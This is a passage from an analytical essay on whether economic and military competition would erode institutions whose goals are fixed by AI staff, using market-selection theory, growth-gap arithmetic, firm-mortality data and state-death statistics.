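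Human-level AI would weaken each of these. Owners could probably set the values of new AI systems directly. Someone with 1% of the world's capital would also own about 1% of its AI workers, and so would receive about 1% of the income from labour. A manager who shares the owner's values exactly, or copies of that manager, could stay in the job indefinitely. The effect on redistribution is the least certain of the four. Christiano suggests that AI systems might win political representation, so that values held by 1% of them would have matching political weight. That may not help the medical-device firm if it operates under a government elected by human voters who want to tax AI-run companies heavily.

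He considers the conclusion plausible but far from certain. If it is right, a locked-in institution keeps its share as long as it reinvests as much as its rivals and earns as high a return.

### Patience and accurate beliefs

In the 1950s, Milton Friedman and other economists defended the assumption that firms maximise profit by arguing that firms that did not would lose their resources to those that did. Lawrence Blume and David Easley gave the name "market selection hypothesis" to the broader idea that markets move wealth towards people who make rational decisions, and worked out when it is true.

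Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, proved their main result for Pareto-optimal allocations, in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing. In these allocations, whether a consumer survives in the long run or dwindles to nothing depends entirely on the consumer's patience and the accuracy of their beliefs. Other tastes, including attitudes to risk, make no difference. The result holds in economies with complete markets, where people can buy and sell claims on every possible future event.

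A survey, Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, sets out a simple version. In each period, chance picks one of several states of the world with fixed probabilities. Each trader has a discount factor β, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of the next period's benefits relative to this period's. Each trader also has beliefs about the probabilities. The survival index is

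log β − I,

where I, the relative entropy, measures how far the beliefs are from the truth. To calculate it, take the true probability of each state, multiply it by the logarithm of the true probability divided by the believed one, and add up the results. It is zero for correct beliefs and positive for any others. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes, in the sense that the trader's consumption tends to zero.

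For example, suppose the state depends on a fair coin and one trader thinks heads has a 60% chance. That trader's relative entropy is about 0.020. If both traders have logarithmic utility (an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich), the mistaken trader's wealth falls by about 2% per period on average, relative to that of an equally patient trader who knows the coin is fair. Having a discount factor of 0.96 instead of 0.97 reduces a trader's relative wealth by about 1% per period. The effects of error and impatience add up, so patience can make up for error. The trader who misjudges the coin but has a discount factor of 0.98 will eventually own almost everything if the only other trader judges it correctly but has a discount factor of 0.95.

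In this model, an institution's final goals count as tastes, so fixing them does not slow its growth unless it also makes the institution less patient or less accurate. An institution whose staff do not age and whose founders wanted their aims served for ever might well be more patient, and so invest more, than rivals that answer to shareholders or voters. Accuracy is a more serious worry. If the religious state protects its creed by keeping its AI systems away from unsettling evidence, or if the creed makes false claims about the world, the state will keep making bad decisions.

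How much ground a slow learner loses depends on what there is to learn. Blume and Easley also consider traders who start out unsure of the probabilities and update on what they see. A trader with more unknown quantities to estimate learns more slowly and eventually vanishes, even though it also learns the truth in the end. This happens very gradually. With one extra unknown, the trader's relative wealth falls roughly as the inverse square root of elapsed time, so dropping from 20% of the total to 1% takes about 600 times as long as the market has already existed. An institution that is slow to learn permanent facts, such as the properties of a metal, therefore loses ground more and more slowly. If the facts keep changing, as customers' needs or enemies' plans do, its beliefs are always somewhat out of date and stay less accurate than those of faster learners.

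The result depends on complete markets, and the survey gives an example without them. Two equally patient traders start with the same wealth and buy an asset that doubles in value every period. One knows this. The other thinks it triples, and so saves more. No market lets the accurate trader bet against the optimist's forecast. The accurate trader's share of their combined wealth is 50% in the first period and 40% in the second, and falls below 1% by the thirteenth. Blume and Easley concede that the example is contrived, but real markets are incomplete in many ways that matter here. The religious state can't buy insurance against invasion, or a contract that pays out if a neighbour's economic model fails.

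Tastes also matter again if the economy keeps growing, because the faster extra consumption loses value to an actor, the less reason it has to save for a richer future. Suppose that each time an actor's consumption doubles, the value of an extra unit halves for the institution's rivals but falls to a quarter for the institution. If all are equally patient and accurate and the economy grows by 3% a year, the survey's formula for growing economies implies that the institution's share of consumption would fall from 20% to 1% in about 207 years. The religious state could be like this, because keeping one religion in force on a fixed territory takes a limited amount of wealth. Once the state has enough, it has little reason to invest more, except for defence.

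*Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008) models a growing economy in which some investors are wrong about its average growth rate. If all investors have the same preferences, the mistaken ones lose out in the long run, but the paper's calibrations show that this process is "excessively slow". If preferences differ even slightly, an investor who makes large, persistent errors can come to dominate the market. A locked-in institution could probably survive a few mistaken doctrines for a long time, provided it saved as much as its rivals.

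Maximising profit is not always the best way for a firm to survive, either. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) describes work by Dutta and Radner on firms whose profits are random. A firm that maximises the expected present value of its dividends keeps its reserves below a certain ceiling, because its owners prefer to take out any money above it. Eventually, a long enough run of losses bankrupts the firm. Firms that hold more in reserve have some chance of lasting indefinitely. Staying in business is one of the medical-device firm's fixed goals, so it could outlive rivals that earn more.

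### The arithmetic of a growth gap

If an institution's share of the total, whether world output or an industry's sales, is x, its odds are x/(1 − x), the ratio of its size to everyone else's. The odds are 0.25 for a share of 20% and about 0.0101 for a share of 1%. Suppose the institution grows at a continuously compounded rate of g per year and everyone else grows at g + s, where s is constant and a gap of one percentage point is 0.01. After t years, the institution's size has been multiplied by e^(gt) and everyone else's by e^((g + s)t), so the odds are the starting odds multiplied by e^(−st).

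For the institution's share to fall from 20% to 1%, its odds have to shrink from 1:4 to 1:99, a factor of 24.75. The natural logarithm of 24.75 is 3.21, so the fall takes 3.21/s years.

| Growth gap (points a year) | Years from 20% to 10% | Years from 20% to 5% | Years from 20% to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 811 | 1,558 | 3,209 |
| 1 | 81 | 156 | 321 |
| 3 | 27 | 52 | 107 |
| 5 | 16 | 31 | 64 |
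| 23 | 3.5 | 7 | 14 |

A one-point gap in annual growth is large by the standards of rich countries today, but it would take more than three centuries to reduce an institution's share of the total from 20% to 1%. A 23-point gap would require, for example, rivals growing at 25% a year while the institution grew at 2%. No large economy has experienced anything close to that, but some people expect it once AI can do all work. If rivals' productivity doubled every year and an institution never upgraded its AI, the gap would be about 69 points even with no difference in investment, and the institution's share would fall to 1% in less than five years.

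The starting share matters less than one might expect. At a one-point gap in growth rates, an institution that starts with a fifth of the total takes 321 years to fall to 1%, while one that starts with half takes 460 years.

Using the average growth rate of an institution's rivals overstates how long the institution takes to lose ground when the rivals grow at different rates. Suppose the institution has 20% of the total, rivals that grow at its own rate have 40%, and rivals that grow three percentage points a year faster have the other 40%. The average gap is 1.5 points, which suggests that the institution will fall to 1% in 214 years. It actually takes about 129, because the fast growers soon make up nearly all of the total. Over long periods, the institution's decline depends mainly on its gap with the fastest rival that sustains its growth.

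The gap should also be measured in long-run growth, not average yearly returns. A rival that gains 60% in half of all years and loses 40% in the other half averages a 10% return a year. But a good year and a bad year together leave it with 96% of what it had, so it shrinks by about 2% a year in the long run. Blume and Easley make this point against the claim that reckless investors survive because they earn higher expected returns. A cautious locked-in institution could outlast rivals that seem to be growing faster, if those rivals are taking risks of this sort.

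### Deriving the gap from what an institution reinvests

In the simplest model, an economy or firm grows at a rate equal to its savings rate times its output per unit of capital, minus depreciation. Suppose each unit of capital produces 0.3 units of output a year, and a rival of the medical-device firm reinvests 30% of its output. The rival grows by 9% a year before depreciation. The firm reinvests only 20%, because supplying poor countries at cost uses up the other 10%, so it grows by 6%. If their equipment wears out at the same rate, the firm grows three percentage points a year more slowly than its rival. At that rate, its market share falls from 20% to 1% in about 107 years.

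The same model can be used to estimate how much some other goals and safeguards would slow growth. If extra testing and supervision used up 5% of an institution's output, and it reinvested 30% of what was left, it would grow 0.45 points a year more slowly than a rival without them. Its share would take about 710 years to fall from 20% to 1%. A religion that required every machine to stop one day in seven would create a gap of about 1.3 points, and the same fall would take about 250 years.

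These figures depend on output per unit of capital staying at 0.3 however much capital there is. In the standard textbook model, which Robert Solow developed in the 1950s, it falls as capital accumulates, because extra machines add less and less output when the number of workers is limited. An economy that saves more therefore becomes richer but does not keep growing faster. If capital earns 30% of income, as in Christiano's illustration, an economy that saves 20% ends up with about 16% less output than one that saves 30%, and then grows at the same rate. An institution that would have had 20% of total output if it saved 30% keeps about 17% indefinitely.

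So the same difference in saving leads either to 1% within about a century or to a permanent 17%, depending on whether more capital can make up for a shortage of workers. Human-level AI would probably make this much easier, because building more computers would add workers as well as machines. Limited land, energy and raw materials could still bring back diminishing returns. Competition through reinvestment is therefore likely to be a stronger check on locked-in institutions after human-level AI than the history of slow-saving countries suggests, but it is hard to say how much stronger.

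### What a million years would require

*AGI and Lock-in* claims that a dominant institution could last for millions of years. A non-dominant institution that starts with a 20% share could stay above 1% for a million years only if its growth gap were below about 0.0003 percentage points a year. In the reinvestment model, it would have to match its rivals' savings rate to within about a thousandth of a percentage point. No institution could be confident of matching them that closely for even a decade. Unless something else stops the decline, any goal with a noticeable yearly cost would eventually make the institution insignificant.

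Even an institution that grows as fast as its rivals on average can lose ground, because luck also moves shares. In Blume and Easley's model, when several traders tie for the highest survival index, their relative wealth follows a random walk. In simple cases, each of them repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to owning everything, leaving the others with almost nothing. Suppose that the difference between an institution's growth and its rivals' averages zero but varies randomly, with a standard deviation of five percentage points a year. An institution that starts with a 20% share has an even chance of falling to 1% within about 9,000 years. With a standard deviation of one point, this takes about 226,000 years.

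Christiano anticipated part of this problem. If chance destroys some of what the world produces, growth falls for everyone and shares stay the same. If chance moves wealth from one owner to another, an investor can protect their share by owning a proportional slice of everything that might benefit. Someone who owns 1% of every asset keeps 1% of the total, whichever assets do well.

An institution can protect itself this way only if its goals and situation let it own a bit of everything. The medical-device firm could buy shares in its competitors, though its founders might well have objected to shares in arms manufacturers. The religious state would find this harder, because most of what it has is territory, people and buildings that it cannot exchange for a stake in other countries. Those countries could also seize whatever it invested abroad.

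### When the formula stops applying

The formula assumes that both sides keep growing, which may not be true. At 1% a year, an economy multiplies by about 10^43 in ten thousand years, and it's hard to see what could support that. Once both sides stop growing, the institution stops losing ground, so its total loss depends on the gap in growth rates multiplied by the number of years the gap lasts. If a gap of five percentage points lasted for 20 years and both sides then ran out of room to grow, the institution's share would fall from 20% to about 8% and stay there. Fast growth driven by AI could reach physical limits sooner, in which case the institution would lose ground quickly but for a shorter time.

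How fast an institution loses ground also depends on what limits growth. If the limits were land and sunlight, a state would keep its share of both for as long as it held its territory, however badly it used them, though rivals could still gain on it by settling uninhabited places, including space. A firm has no such protection, because a competitor can take its customers without crossing a border.

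Technical progress may end before growth does. An institution that is slow to adopt new methods will catch up once there are no more to adopt, and from then on its caution will no longer hold it back. Christiano similarly argues that once technology is stable enough, the same AI manager can stay in place indefinitely without much disadvantage. A locked-in institution is therefore in the most danger while technology is changing fastest. If it gets through that period with a reasonable share, it may keep most of that share, though it would still lose ground until resources ran out if it saved less than its competitors.

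The gap may also change as the institution falls behind. Copying a method is usually cheaper than inventing it, so the further behind the institution is, the more it can gain from imitation. This could hold it at a constant distance from the leaders instead of letting it shrink towards nothing. But some costs do not shrink with the institution. The device firm has to pay for the same safety approvals whether it sells a thousand machines or a million, and the religious state needs a minimum amount of research to keep its own AI secure. Below a certain size, these costs would take up more and more of the budget and the gap would widen. An institution seems more likely to catch up if it can buy or copy what it needs from outside than if it insists on making everything itself, in which case the gap is more likely to widen.

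An institution can get richer even as its share shrinks. If it grows at 2% a year and its rivals at 3%, it will have 1% of the total after 321 years, but it will be about 600 times its original size. The religious state might then be enforcing its religion more thoroughly than ever.

The formula gives the date when an institution becomes small, which may differ from the date when it becomes easy to remove. The two dates are probably close together for the firm, but a nuclear arsenal could keep the religious state hard to remove long after it becomes small.

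## Estimating how strongly markets remove firms

Better-run competitors endanger the medical-device firm only if markets make weak firms shrink or close. Data on tens of thousands of companies suggest that markets do this, but only weakly while people run the companies. The effect might be much stronger if AI systems ran them.

### Why markets might select

In 1950, the economist Armen Alchian argued that economists could predict how firms behave without assuming that managers calculate well. Nobody knows in advance which decision will bring the most profit, but firms that happen to make profits survive and firms that lose money disappear. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Anyone who knows which road that is can predict where the traffic will be later. In Alchian's account, a firm needs a positive profit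 to survive, not the greatest possible profit, so it has to do well enough against its actual competitors but need not be the best.

Sidney Winter objected in the 1960s that this is not enough. The market responds to what a firm does now, but what the firm does next year depends on its decision rules. A firm that set the right price by luck may set the wrong one when costs change. Selection can improve an industry only if rules persist and the firms with good rules expand. Profitable firms may pay out their profits to owners instead of expanding, and a large firm's size may protect it from a small one with better rules. A locked-in firm meets the persistence condition unusually well, at least for its goals, so selection would have something stable to act on.

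Richard Nelson and Winter built a theory around these conditions in their 1982 book *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*. Their firms follow routines, which play the role of genes. Firms with poor profits search for better routines, often by imitating others, and firms with good profits expand. Many later models use a simple rule for market shares, which Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, write as

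Δs = f(π − Π) × s,

where s is a firm's market share, Δs is its change over a period, π is the firm's productivity and Π is the industry average. The function f rises with the gap, so firms above the average gain share and firms below it lose share. A constant gap produces the steady decline in the share formula.

The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued in 1977 that organisations rarely manage to change enough to save themselves, so industries change mainly because some kinds of organisation die and others replace them. In 1984 they argued that selection itself produces inertia, because customers and investors prefer organisations that deliver consistent quality and can account for their decisions. An organisation can do this only by reproducing its structure from day to day, which makes the structure hard to change. They also argued that altering any core feature exposes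 an old organisation to the high death rate of a new one. They put stated goals first among these features, ahead of forms of authority, core technology and marketing strategy.

If they are right, the device firm benefits from never reopening its goals. The benefit is probably smaller when its rivals also use AI staff. Reorganising is risky for human organisations largely because people have to learn new roles and build trust with new colleagues, whereas a rival might retrain its AI staff in days. Inertia also helps only while conditions change slowly relative to the time reorganising takes.

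### How far productivity decides growth

If markets removed weak firms quickly, firms in the same industry would be about equally productive. *The Sources and Consequences of Productivity Differences* (Syverson 2012) reports large and lasting gaps even in industries as narrow as the making of saw blades. Syverson found that in the average American manufacturing industry, defined this narrowly, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes 1.92 times as much from the same measured inputs as a plant at the 10th percentile. Some of this gap probably reflects differences that the statistics miss, such as how well workers are trained.

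Because productivity varies this much, a firm can have a sizable handicap and still be more productive than many of its rivals. Suppose productivity follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with Syverson's spread. A firm in the middle of its industry that loses 5% of its output to extra supervision drops to about the 42nd percentile. If its rivals' productivity doubles every year, a firm that upgrades its AI three months late is about 84% as productive as they are and drops to about the 25th. That is a serious handicap, but about a quarter of the plants in an ordinary industry are even less productive. A firm that froze its AI model would fall below more than 99% of those rivals within a year.

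Dosi and colleagues studied 36,144 manufacturing firms with at least 20 employees between 2000 and 2007. They split each industry's productivity growth into a part from firms improving and a part from employment shifting between firms. They also estimated how much of the variation in firms' sales growth their productivity explains. The table gives the result for the median industry in each country.

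| Country | Firms | Productivity growth from shifts between firms | Variation in sales growth that productivity explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 15,371 | 10% | 19% |
| Germany | 7,296 | −1% | 18% |
| United Kingdom | 10,428 | 6% | 14% |
| United States | 3,049 | 9% | 15% |

Almost all productivity growth came from individual firms becoming more productive. In the median German industry, employment moved slightly towards less productive firms. Selection was no stronger in Britain and the United States, where one might expect freer markets to be harsher, and no industry had consistently strong selection in all four countries. Selection was somewhat stronger among small and medium-sized firms.

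Of the part of firms' growth that productivity could explain, changes in productivity explained nearly all and its level almost none. A firm that becomes 10% more productive relative to its industry sells about 2% more that year, but gains no further growth advantage the next year. If this also held for AI-run firms, a locked-in firm with a constant handicap, such as the three-month delay, would lose some sales when the handicap appeared and then keep its share. A firm that fell another 10% behind every year would grow about two percentage points a year more slowly, and its market share would take about 160 years to fall from 20% to 1%.

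That last figure is too optimistic, because after 20 years the firm would be about an eighth as productive as its rivals and could not pay its bills. The estimates describe only firms that stayed in the data, because the researchers could not tell a firm that closed from one whose records were missing. We can therefore learn little from them about how often very unproductive firms go bankrupt. Within the range the estimates cover, though, selection probably is weak. Dosi and colleagues expected the most likely biases, such as the one from leaving out research spending that raises both productivity and sales, to make productivity look more important than it is.

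Efficient firms may take their advantage as profit rather than growth. Secchi (2010), in *Corporate performances and market selection. Some comparative evidence*, found that more efficient Italian and French firms earned persistently higher profits, but that neither efficiency nor profit had much connection with growth. Yang, Cozzarin and Heinrich (2025), in *Productivity dispersion and firm growth in Canada*, used company tax records and found that growth in firms' fixed assets rose with labour productivity up to a point and then fell, so the most productive firms were not expanding fastest.

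*Scalable versus Productive Technologies* finds that productivity rises with revenue only up to about the 90th percentile and declines sharply among the very largest firms. Returns to scale, the extra output a firm gets when it increases all its inputs together, keep rising with revenue. A firm whose staff is software might scale unusually well because it could add experienced workers by buying computers. Fixed goals would not prevent this, so a locked-in firm might grow very large despite being less productive than its rivals.

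### How often firms disappear, and why

Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015), in *The mortality of companies*, studied 26,561 companies listed on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. They dated a company's birth from its first reported sales and its death from when it stopped reporting them. About half of any group of companies had disappeared after ten years. Estimates of this half-life ranged from 7 to 12 years, depending mostly on how the method treated companies that were still alive at the end of the period. The half-life was similar across business sectors.

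The companies' yearly risk of death was roughly the same at every age. This fits neither Hannan and Freeman's expectation that older organisations are more reliable and so less likely to die, nor the opposite theory that organisations become rigid with age and die more often. Companies that were larger when they listed their shares lived longer. However, the data leave out the most dangerous years, because they cover only companies that had already grown enough to list. About half of all new firms close within five years, according to research that Dosi and colleagues cite.

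Reports that companies now die much younger than before call for some caution. *Die Another Day* (2015), by the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), found that the life span of US listed companies had nearly halved in three decades. The Fiscal Times' *U.S. Companies Are Dying Faster Than Ever* (2015) covered the same research and reported that almost one in ten failed each year, four times the rate in 1965. BCG drew partly on the database that Daepp and colleagues used, which records almost no deaths in its first 20 years. Daepp and colleagues attribute this to survival bias, because companies that died early are missing from the records. A comparison with 1965 therefore probably exaggerates the rise in the failure rate.

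For a locked-in firm, why companies disappear matters more than when. Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45.1% of disappearances, bankruptcy and liquidation together for only 8%, loss of listing for 15.2%, and reasons classed as "other" for 28%. With a half-life of ten years, a company has about a 7% chance of disappearing in any year. If bankruptcy and liquidation were the only causes, the half-life would be about 125 years. If every "other" disappearance was also a failure, it would be about 28 years.

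Takeovers are the main way that markets could convert a locked-in firm. When one human company buys another, the staff and their habits usually come with it, and the new owners may struggle to change them. A buyer with the right to rewrite an AI-run firm's systems could retrain them all at once. But a locked-in firm could also be the buyer, and it could replace the staff of the company it bought with copies of its own AI systems, with the same goals.

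### Why companies hardly evolve

The American geneticist George Price published an equation in 1970 that describes how selection changes the average of any trait in a population. It can be written in words as

change in the average = effect of selection + effect of imperfect copying

and in symbols as

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz).

Here z is the trait, such as a firm's efficiency, and z̄ is its average across all firms. A firm's w is the number of successors it leaves divided by the average number per firm. A successor might be a spin-off, an imitator or the same firm some years later. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is large when firms with more of the trait leave many more successors. In the last term, Δz is the difference in the trait between a firm's successors and the firm itself, and E is the average over all firms.

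For example, suppose average efficiency is 100 and selection adds two points per generation. If successors copied their parents exactly, the average would rise by two points every generation for as long as firms continued to differ as much. If each successor instead keeps only half of its parent's difference from 100, the copying term is −1 in the first generation, so the average rises by one point. Each later generation also loses half of what earlier ones gained, so the average never rises more than two points above 100. That limit would be 18 points if successors kept 90% of the difference, and 198 points if they kept 99%.

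Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, used the equation to argue that companies hardly evolve. Much of a company's character comes from its senior people, and a chief executive cannot split in two when the company creates a spin-off. DNA copies itself with about one error per hundred million letters per generation, so a gene with a 3% advantage can spread over 768 generations, and other genes can then build on it. Companies have had perhaps ten generations, and each copied the last poorly. Yudkowsky accepted that incompetent companies go bankrupt, but he compared this with stars. Those that burn out early are missing from the night sky, but new stars do not inherit long life from the ones that remain. He concluded that a company's complex abilities come mainly from people designing them.

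The writer Gwern Branwen makes a similar case in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*. Companies vary and markets select among them, but companies cannot replicate. If they could, the descendants of a few exceptional firms would have taken over industry after industry. Instead, large companies often survive through inertia, monopoly or friendly regulators. Bankruptcy also gives a company little information about its mistakes, because it shows only that millions of decisions, taken together, were not good enough.

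Markets can still remove a particular weak firm, because that takes only one round of selection, whereas Yudkowsky's argument is about building complex abilities over many generations. A reader made a similar point in a comment on the essay, noting that a single self-replicating machine that lost its off switch could spread disastrously without evolving further.

The productivity growth in Dosi and colleagues' data can be divided into nearly the same two parts as in Price's equation, although they do not mention the equation. The term for imperfect copying was large and positive in their data because firms learned. The equation can also track goals. When a human company's goals gradually change, the change belongs to the copying term. For a firm with value stability, that term is zero. In an industry made up entirely of locked-in firms, competition could not change any firm's goals, so the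 mix of goals could change only if some firms grew faster than others, closed, or were replaced by newcomers.

### Firms that could copy themselves exactly

Branwen's argument about replication depends on companies being made of people. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, argues in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025) that AI would remove this obstacle because AI workers can be copied. He describes a company that could copy its best engineer a thousand times, copy a whole team that works well together, and even fill its middle management with copies of the chief executive. New branches would inherit skills and working habits that human spin-offs usually lose. Patel expects markets to select among such firms faster than ever before, though he puts only 25% confidence in the overall picture.

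Exact copying would strengthen selection because improvements would accumulate. In the efficiency example, the limit on the average rises steeply as copying gets closer to perfect, and with perfect copying there is no fixed limit. Generations could also be much shorter, because a successful device maker might open a copy of itself in another country as soon as it had the computers, factory space and permits, without spending years hiring and training staff. A less productive locked-in firm could then face several competitors as productive as the best one.

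But exact copying also reduces the variation that selection acts on. Yudkowsky gave the example of a proposal to encrypt the building instructions of self-copying nanodevices, so that a single error would scramble them and no altered version could reproduce. Markets could reach a similar state if one company's copies supplied almost everything. Suppose an industry has two kinds of firm, one of which always grows slightly faster. When each has half the market, shares shift about 25 times faster than when one has 99%. If a locked-in firm's copies filled the market, they might face little selection until a different kind of competitor entered and grew.

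Which differences remained between firms could matter even more. Today, a 5% cost from fixed goals is small beside a nearly twofold spread in productivity, and good management or luck can easily make up for it. If every device maker rented the same AI model, much of that spread might disappear, and the 5% could become the largest difference left. Markets would then select mainly on goals and owners' willingness to reinvest. Selection could be slow because the difference is small, but firms would find it harder to escape.

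Patel expects other differences to last. General Motors could hire Tesla's engineers, or copy equally skilled AI ones, but would still lack Tesla's self-driving model and the driving data behind it. When labour is easy to copy, private data and intellectual property become a firm's main protection. The device firm would benefit from having decades of records on how its machines perform in clinics, and would suffer if a rival had such records.

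Patel also expects firms to become much larger, because AI staff could coordinate very easily inside one company. Following Branwen, he argues that profits and losses would still have to discipline these firms, since a company's internal plans can drift from what customers want. Losses could lead a locked-in firm to correct its methods and prices, but if its goals caused the losses, the market could only shrink the firm or put it out of business.

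### What shields a weak firm

Customers may stay with a worse supplier because leaving is expensive. Hospitals have trained staff on the device firm's machines and would need time and money to approve replacements. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models this for companies that buy AI systems. A customer with high switching costs gains little from discovering a problem, so it monitors its supplier less, and the supplier does less to prevent harm. In a worked example with illustrative numbers, raising the switching cost from 1 to 9 increases the chance of harm from 27% to 37%. Switching costs would protect the device firm's existing sales but also make it harder for the firm to win customers from its rivals.

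Lenders and governments can keep an unprofitable firm in business. In the 1990s, Japanese banks kept lending to companies that could not repay them, partly to avoid admitting the losses. The Italian state supported Alitalia through decades of financial trouble before the airline stopped flying in 2021. A locked-in firm with state support can last as long as the state is willing to pay, so its survival depends more on politics than on its market.

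AI companies might get a stronger form of protection. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) describes a scenario in which governments facing geopolitical competition give leading AI companies their own legal and regulatory regime. The companies then absorb much of the economy and become part of the security state. Carvalho considers this outcome unlikely but very harmful. A locked-in AI developer with this protection would face little risk from bankruptcy courts. The device firm would be unlikely to get the same protection, because its refusal to sell to armies would make it much less useful to a security state.

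Patient owners can protect a firm without any public money. The Carlsberg Foundation, which a Danish brewer set up in 1876, still controls the Carlsberg brewery. If the device firm's founders left their shares to a foundation that could never sell them, no buyer could acquire the firm and rewrite its AI systems. The foundation could also accept low profits for decades, as long as the firm covered its costs. AI managers might also make owners patient against their will. Patel worries that an AI firm's managers would know everything about it and outside shareholders almost nothing, which would make it hard for shareholders to force a change.

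Daepp and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of how much foundation ownership could help a firm survive. A device firm with the average listed company's risk of disappearing has about a 3% chance of lasting 50 years. If the foundation ruled out every cause of disappearance except bankruptcy and liquidation, the chance would be about 76%, or about 29% if all disappearances classed as "other" also counted as failures. Both foundation estimates may be too high, because some takeovers rescue companies that would otherwise have gone bankrupt. At 76% per 50 years, the firm's chance of lasting a thousand years would be about one in 256, unless it could keep lowering its yearly risk as it grew.

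## Estimating how strongly rivalry removes states

The religious state faces pressure mainly from other states, not from creditors or buyers. Many scholars of international relations think this pressure works rather like a market, in which badly organised states learn from stronger ones or disappear. The comparison is partly right. Between 1816 and 1945, about one state in two hundred disappeared each year. Since then conquest has been rare, and many weak states have survived.

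### Why rivalry might select among states

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz made a well-known version of the argument in 1979. No authority above states protects them. Some states put survival ahead of any other short-term gain, and they pursue survival fairly efficiently. In a passage quoted in the reading notes *Waltz Theory of International Politics*, Waltz concludes that these states set the conditions in which all the others have to act. A government that would rather spend its money on other things still has to deal with neighbours that spend theirs on weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) applies similar reasoning to AI, which could become the source of economic competitiveness and a means of dominating rivals militarily.

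The sociologist Charles Tilly thought that war also made states stronger, because rulers who had to fight needed more money and built administrations to collect it. *War Interaction Capacity and the Structures of State Systems* questions this, arguing that leaders face competition at home and try to maximise their resources however much pressure comes from abroad. If that is right, a state whose AI staff don't compete for office lacks one of the usual reasons to build up its strength, and the motive would have to come from its goals.

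Allan Dafoe (2015) calls his version of the theory military-economic adaptationism. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) summarises it as the view that people may be free to make uncompetitive choices locally and for a while, but economic and military competition constrains what happens on a large scale. The theory can therefore be true of continents over centuries even if it can't be used to predict when, or whether, a particular uncompetitive state will fall, and one locked-in state could be a local exception for a very long time.

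Europe between about 1300 and 1650 shows how such competition can work. Three kinds of state were trying to profit from the growth of long-distance trade: territorial kingdoms such as France, city-states such as Venice, and leagues of trading towns such as the Hanseatic League. The kingdoms won, although the cities had often been richer. In the mid-fifteenth century, Venice and its mainland possessions had 60% more revenue than France and more than twice as much as England.

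Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional Selection in International Relations*, explains the outcome by how each kind of state was organised. A king with authority over a bounded territory could gradually standardise coinage, weights and law. He could also make towns pay their share of common needs, and make promises to foreign governments that bound all his subjects. The Hanseatic League could do none of this reliably. When England accused its members of piracy, the League replied that it had no control over individual towns. Venice could make binding agreements, but it never unified its own territory, and its subject towns often favoured a foreign power that threatened Venice.

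Conquest was only part of the process. Towns left the Hanseatic League for the protection of territorial rulers, and German princes copied the administration and law of territorial states. Diplomatic recognition also mattered. The princes who negotiated the Peace of Westphalia in 1648 refused to recognise the League, but they admitted Bremen, Hamburg and Lübeck as individual cities. Bremen and Hamburg then remained independent for centuries despite very modest resources. The Italian city-states declined slowly and formally ended only when Napoleon absorbed them.

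These losers failed because they could not control their own members, which a state with loyal AI staff should do very well. Spruyt's explanation does not depend on anyone's final goals, so the religious state could adopt the winning form of organisation and use it to enforce its creed. Its human subjects might still side with an invader, as Venice's did. The Aztec empire, which lasted about a century, also fell to an alliance of Spaniards and local peoples.

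Rivalry also pushes states to copy technology. According to *Technological Change and the International System*, countries over the past two hundred years adopted new technologies faster when power was less concentrated in a few states, and governments' efforts to promote adoption were related to worry about rising competition. A locked-in state would also face that pressure and could respond unless it had frozen its AI models.

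### How often states have died

In *The Return of Conquest?* (2022), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal defines state death as a state's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state. By her count, a state died every three years on average between 1816 and 1945, at a time when the world had about a third as many states as it has now. About a quarter of all states died violently at some point in that period. In her earlier book, *State Death* (2007), Fazal counts nearly half of the states that existed in 1816 as gone.

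These counts imply the yearly risks in the table, assuming an average of about 65 states before 1945 and a constant risk. The figure for violent state deaths is probably a little low, because the calculation assumes every state existed for the whole period.

| What the count covers | Yearly risk | Half-life |
|---|---|---|
| All state deaths, 1816–1945 | 0.51% | 135 years |
| Violent state deaths, 1816–1945 | 0.22% | 310 years |
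| Disappearance by 2007 of states that existed in 1816 | 0.36% | 190 years |
| Disappearance of listed North American companies, 1950–2009 | 6.7% | 10 years |

Even in a violent era, states were more than ten times as durable as listed companies. At a yearly risk of 0.51%, a state has a 77% chance of lasting 50 years, almost the same as the estimate for a device firm that a foundation protects from takeover. Its chance of lasting a thousand years is about one in 170.

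Deaths at this rate change the mix of states very slowly. Suppose a fifth of all states had a trait that doubled their annual risk of dying from 0.5% to 1%, and that new states had the trait in the same proportion as surviving states. The share of states with the trait would take more than six centuries to fall to 1%. The territorial state displaced its competitors faster, in about 350 years, partly because people copied it or moved their loyalty to it.

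The least efficient states were not reliably the ones that died. States between two rivals were especially likely to die, and the statistical link between a state's power and its survival is weak. Austria, Prussia and Russia divided Poland among themselves between 1772 and 1795, and Poland did not become independent again for more than a century. Japan annexed Korea after wars with China and Russia. Having two hostile great powers as neighbours could matter more to the religious state's survival than a growth gap of a percentage point or two.

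About half of the states that died violently after 1816 later came back. Fazal identifies nationalist resistance as an important predictor of their return, and notes that few occupations have achieved their long-term political aims. A locked-in state might be easier to revive than an ordinary one, because hidden copies of its AI systems could restore it exactly, given hardware to run on and some way to retake the territory. But it might be harder to revive if the conqueror found every copy, because the old regime would then depend on its human subjects wanting it back, and many of them might not.

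After 1945 violent state death became much rarer. There were about five cases in 77 years, even on a generous count that includes South Vietnam in 1975, Cambodia after Vietnam's invasion in 1978, Kuwait in 1990 and the American occupations of Afghanistan and Iraq. With roughly 150 states on average, that is a yearly risk of about 0.04% per state, a fifth of the earlier rate. *what's the difference?* (2022) quotes Fazal's observation that voluntary unions, such as Germany's, and voluntary dissolutions, such as Czechoslovakia's, now far outnumber violent deaths.

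### What the norm against conquest protects

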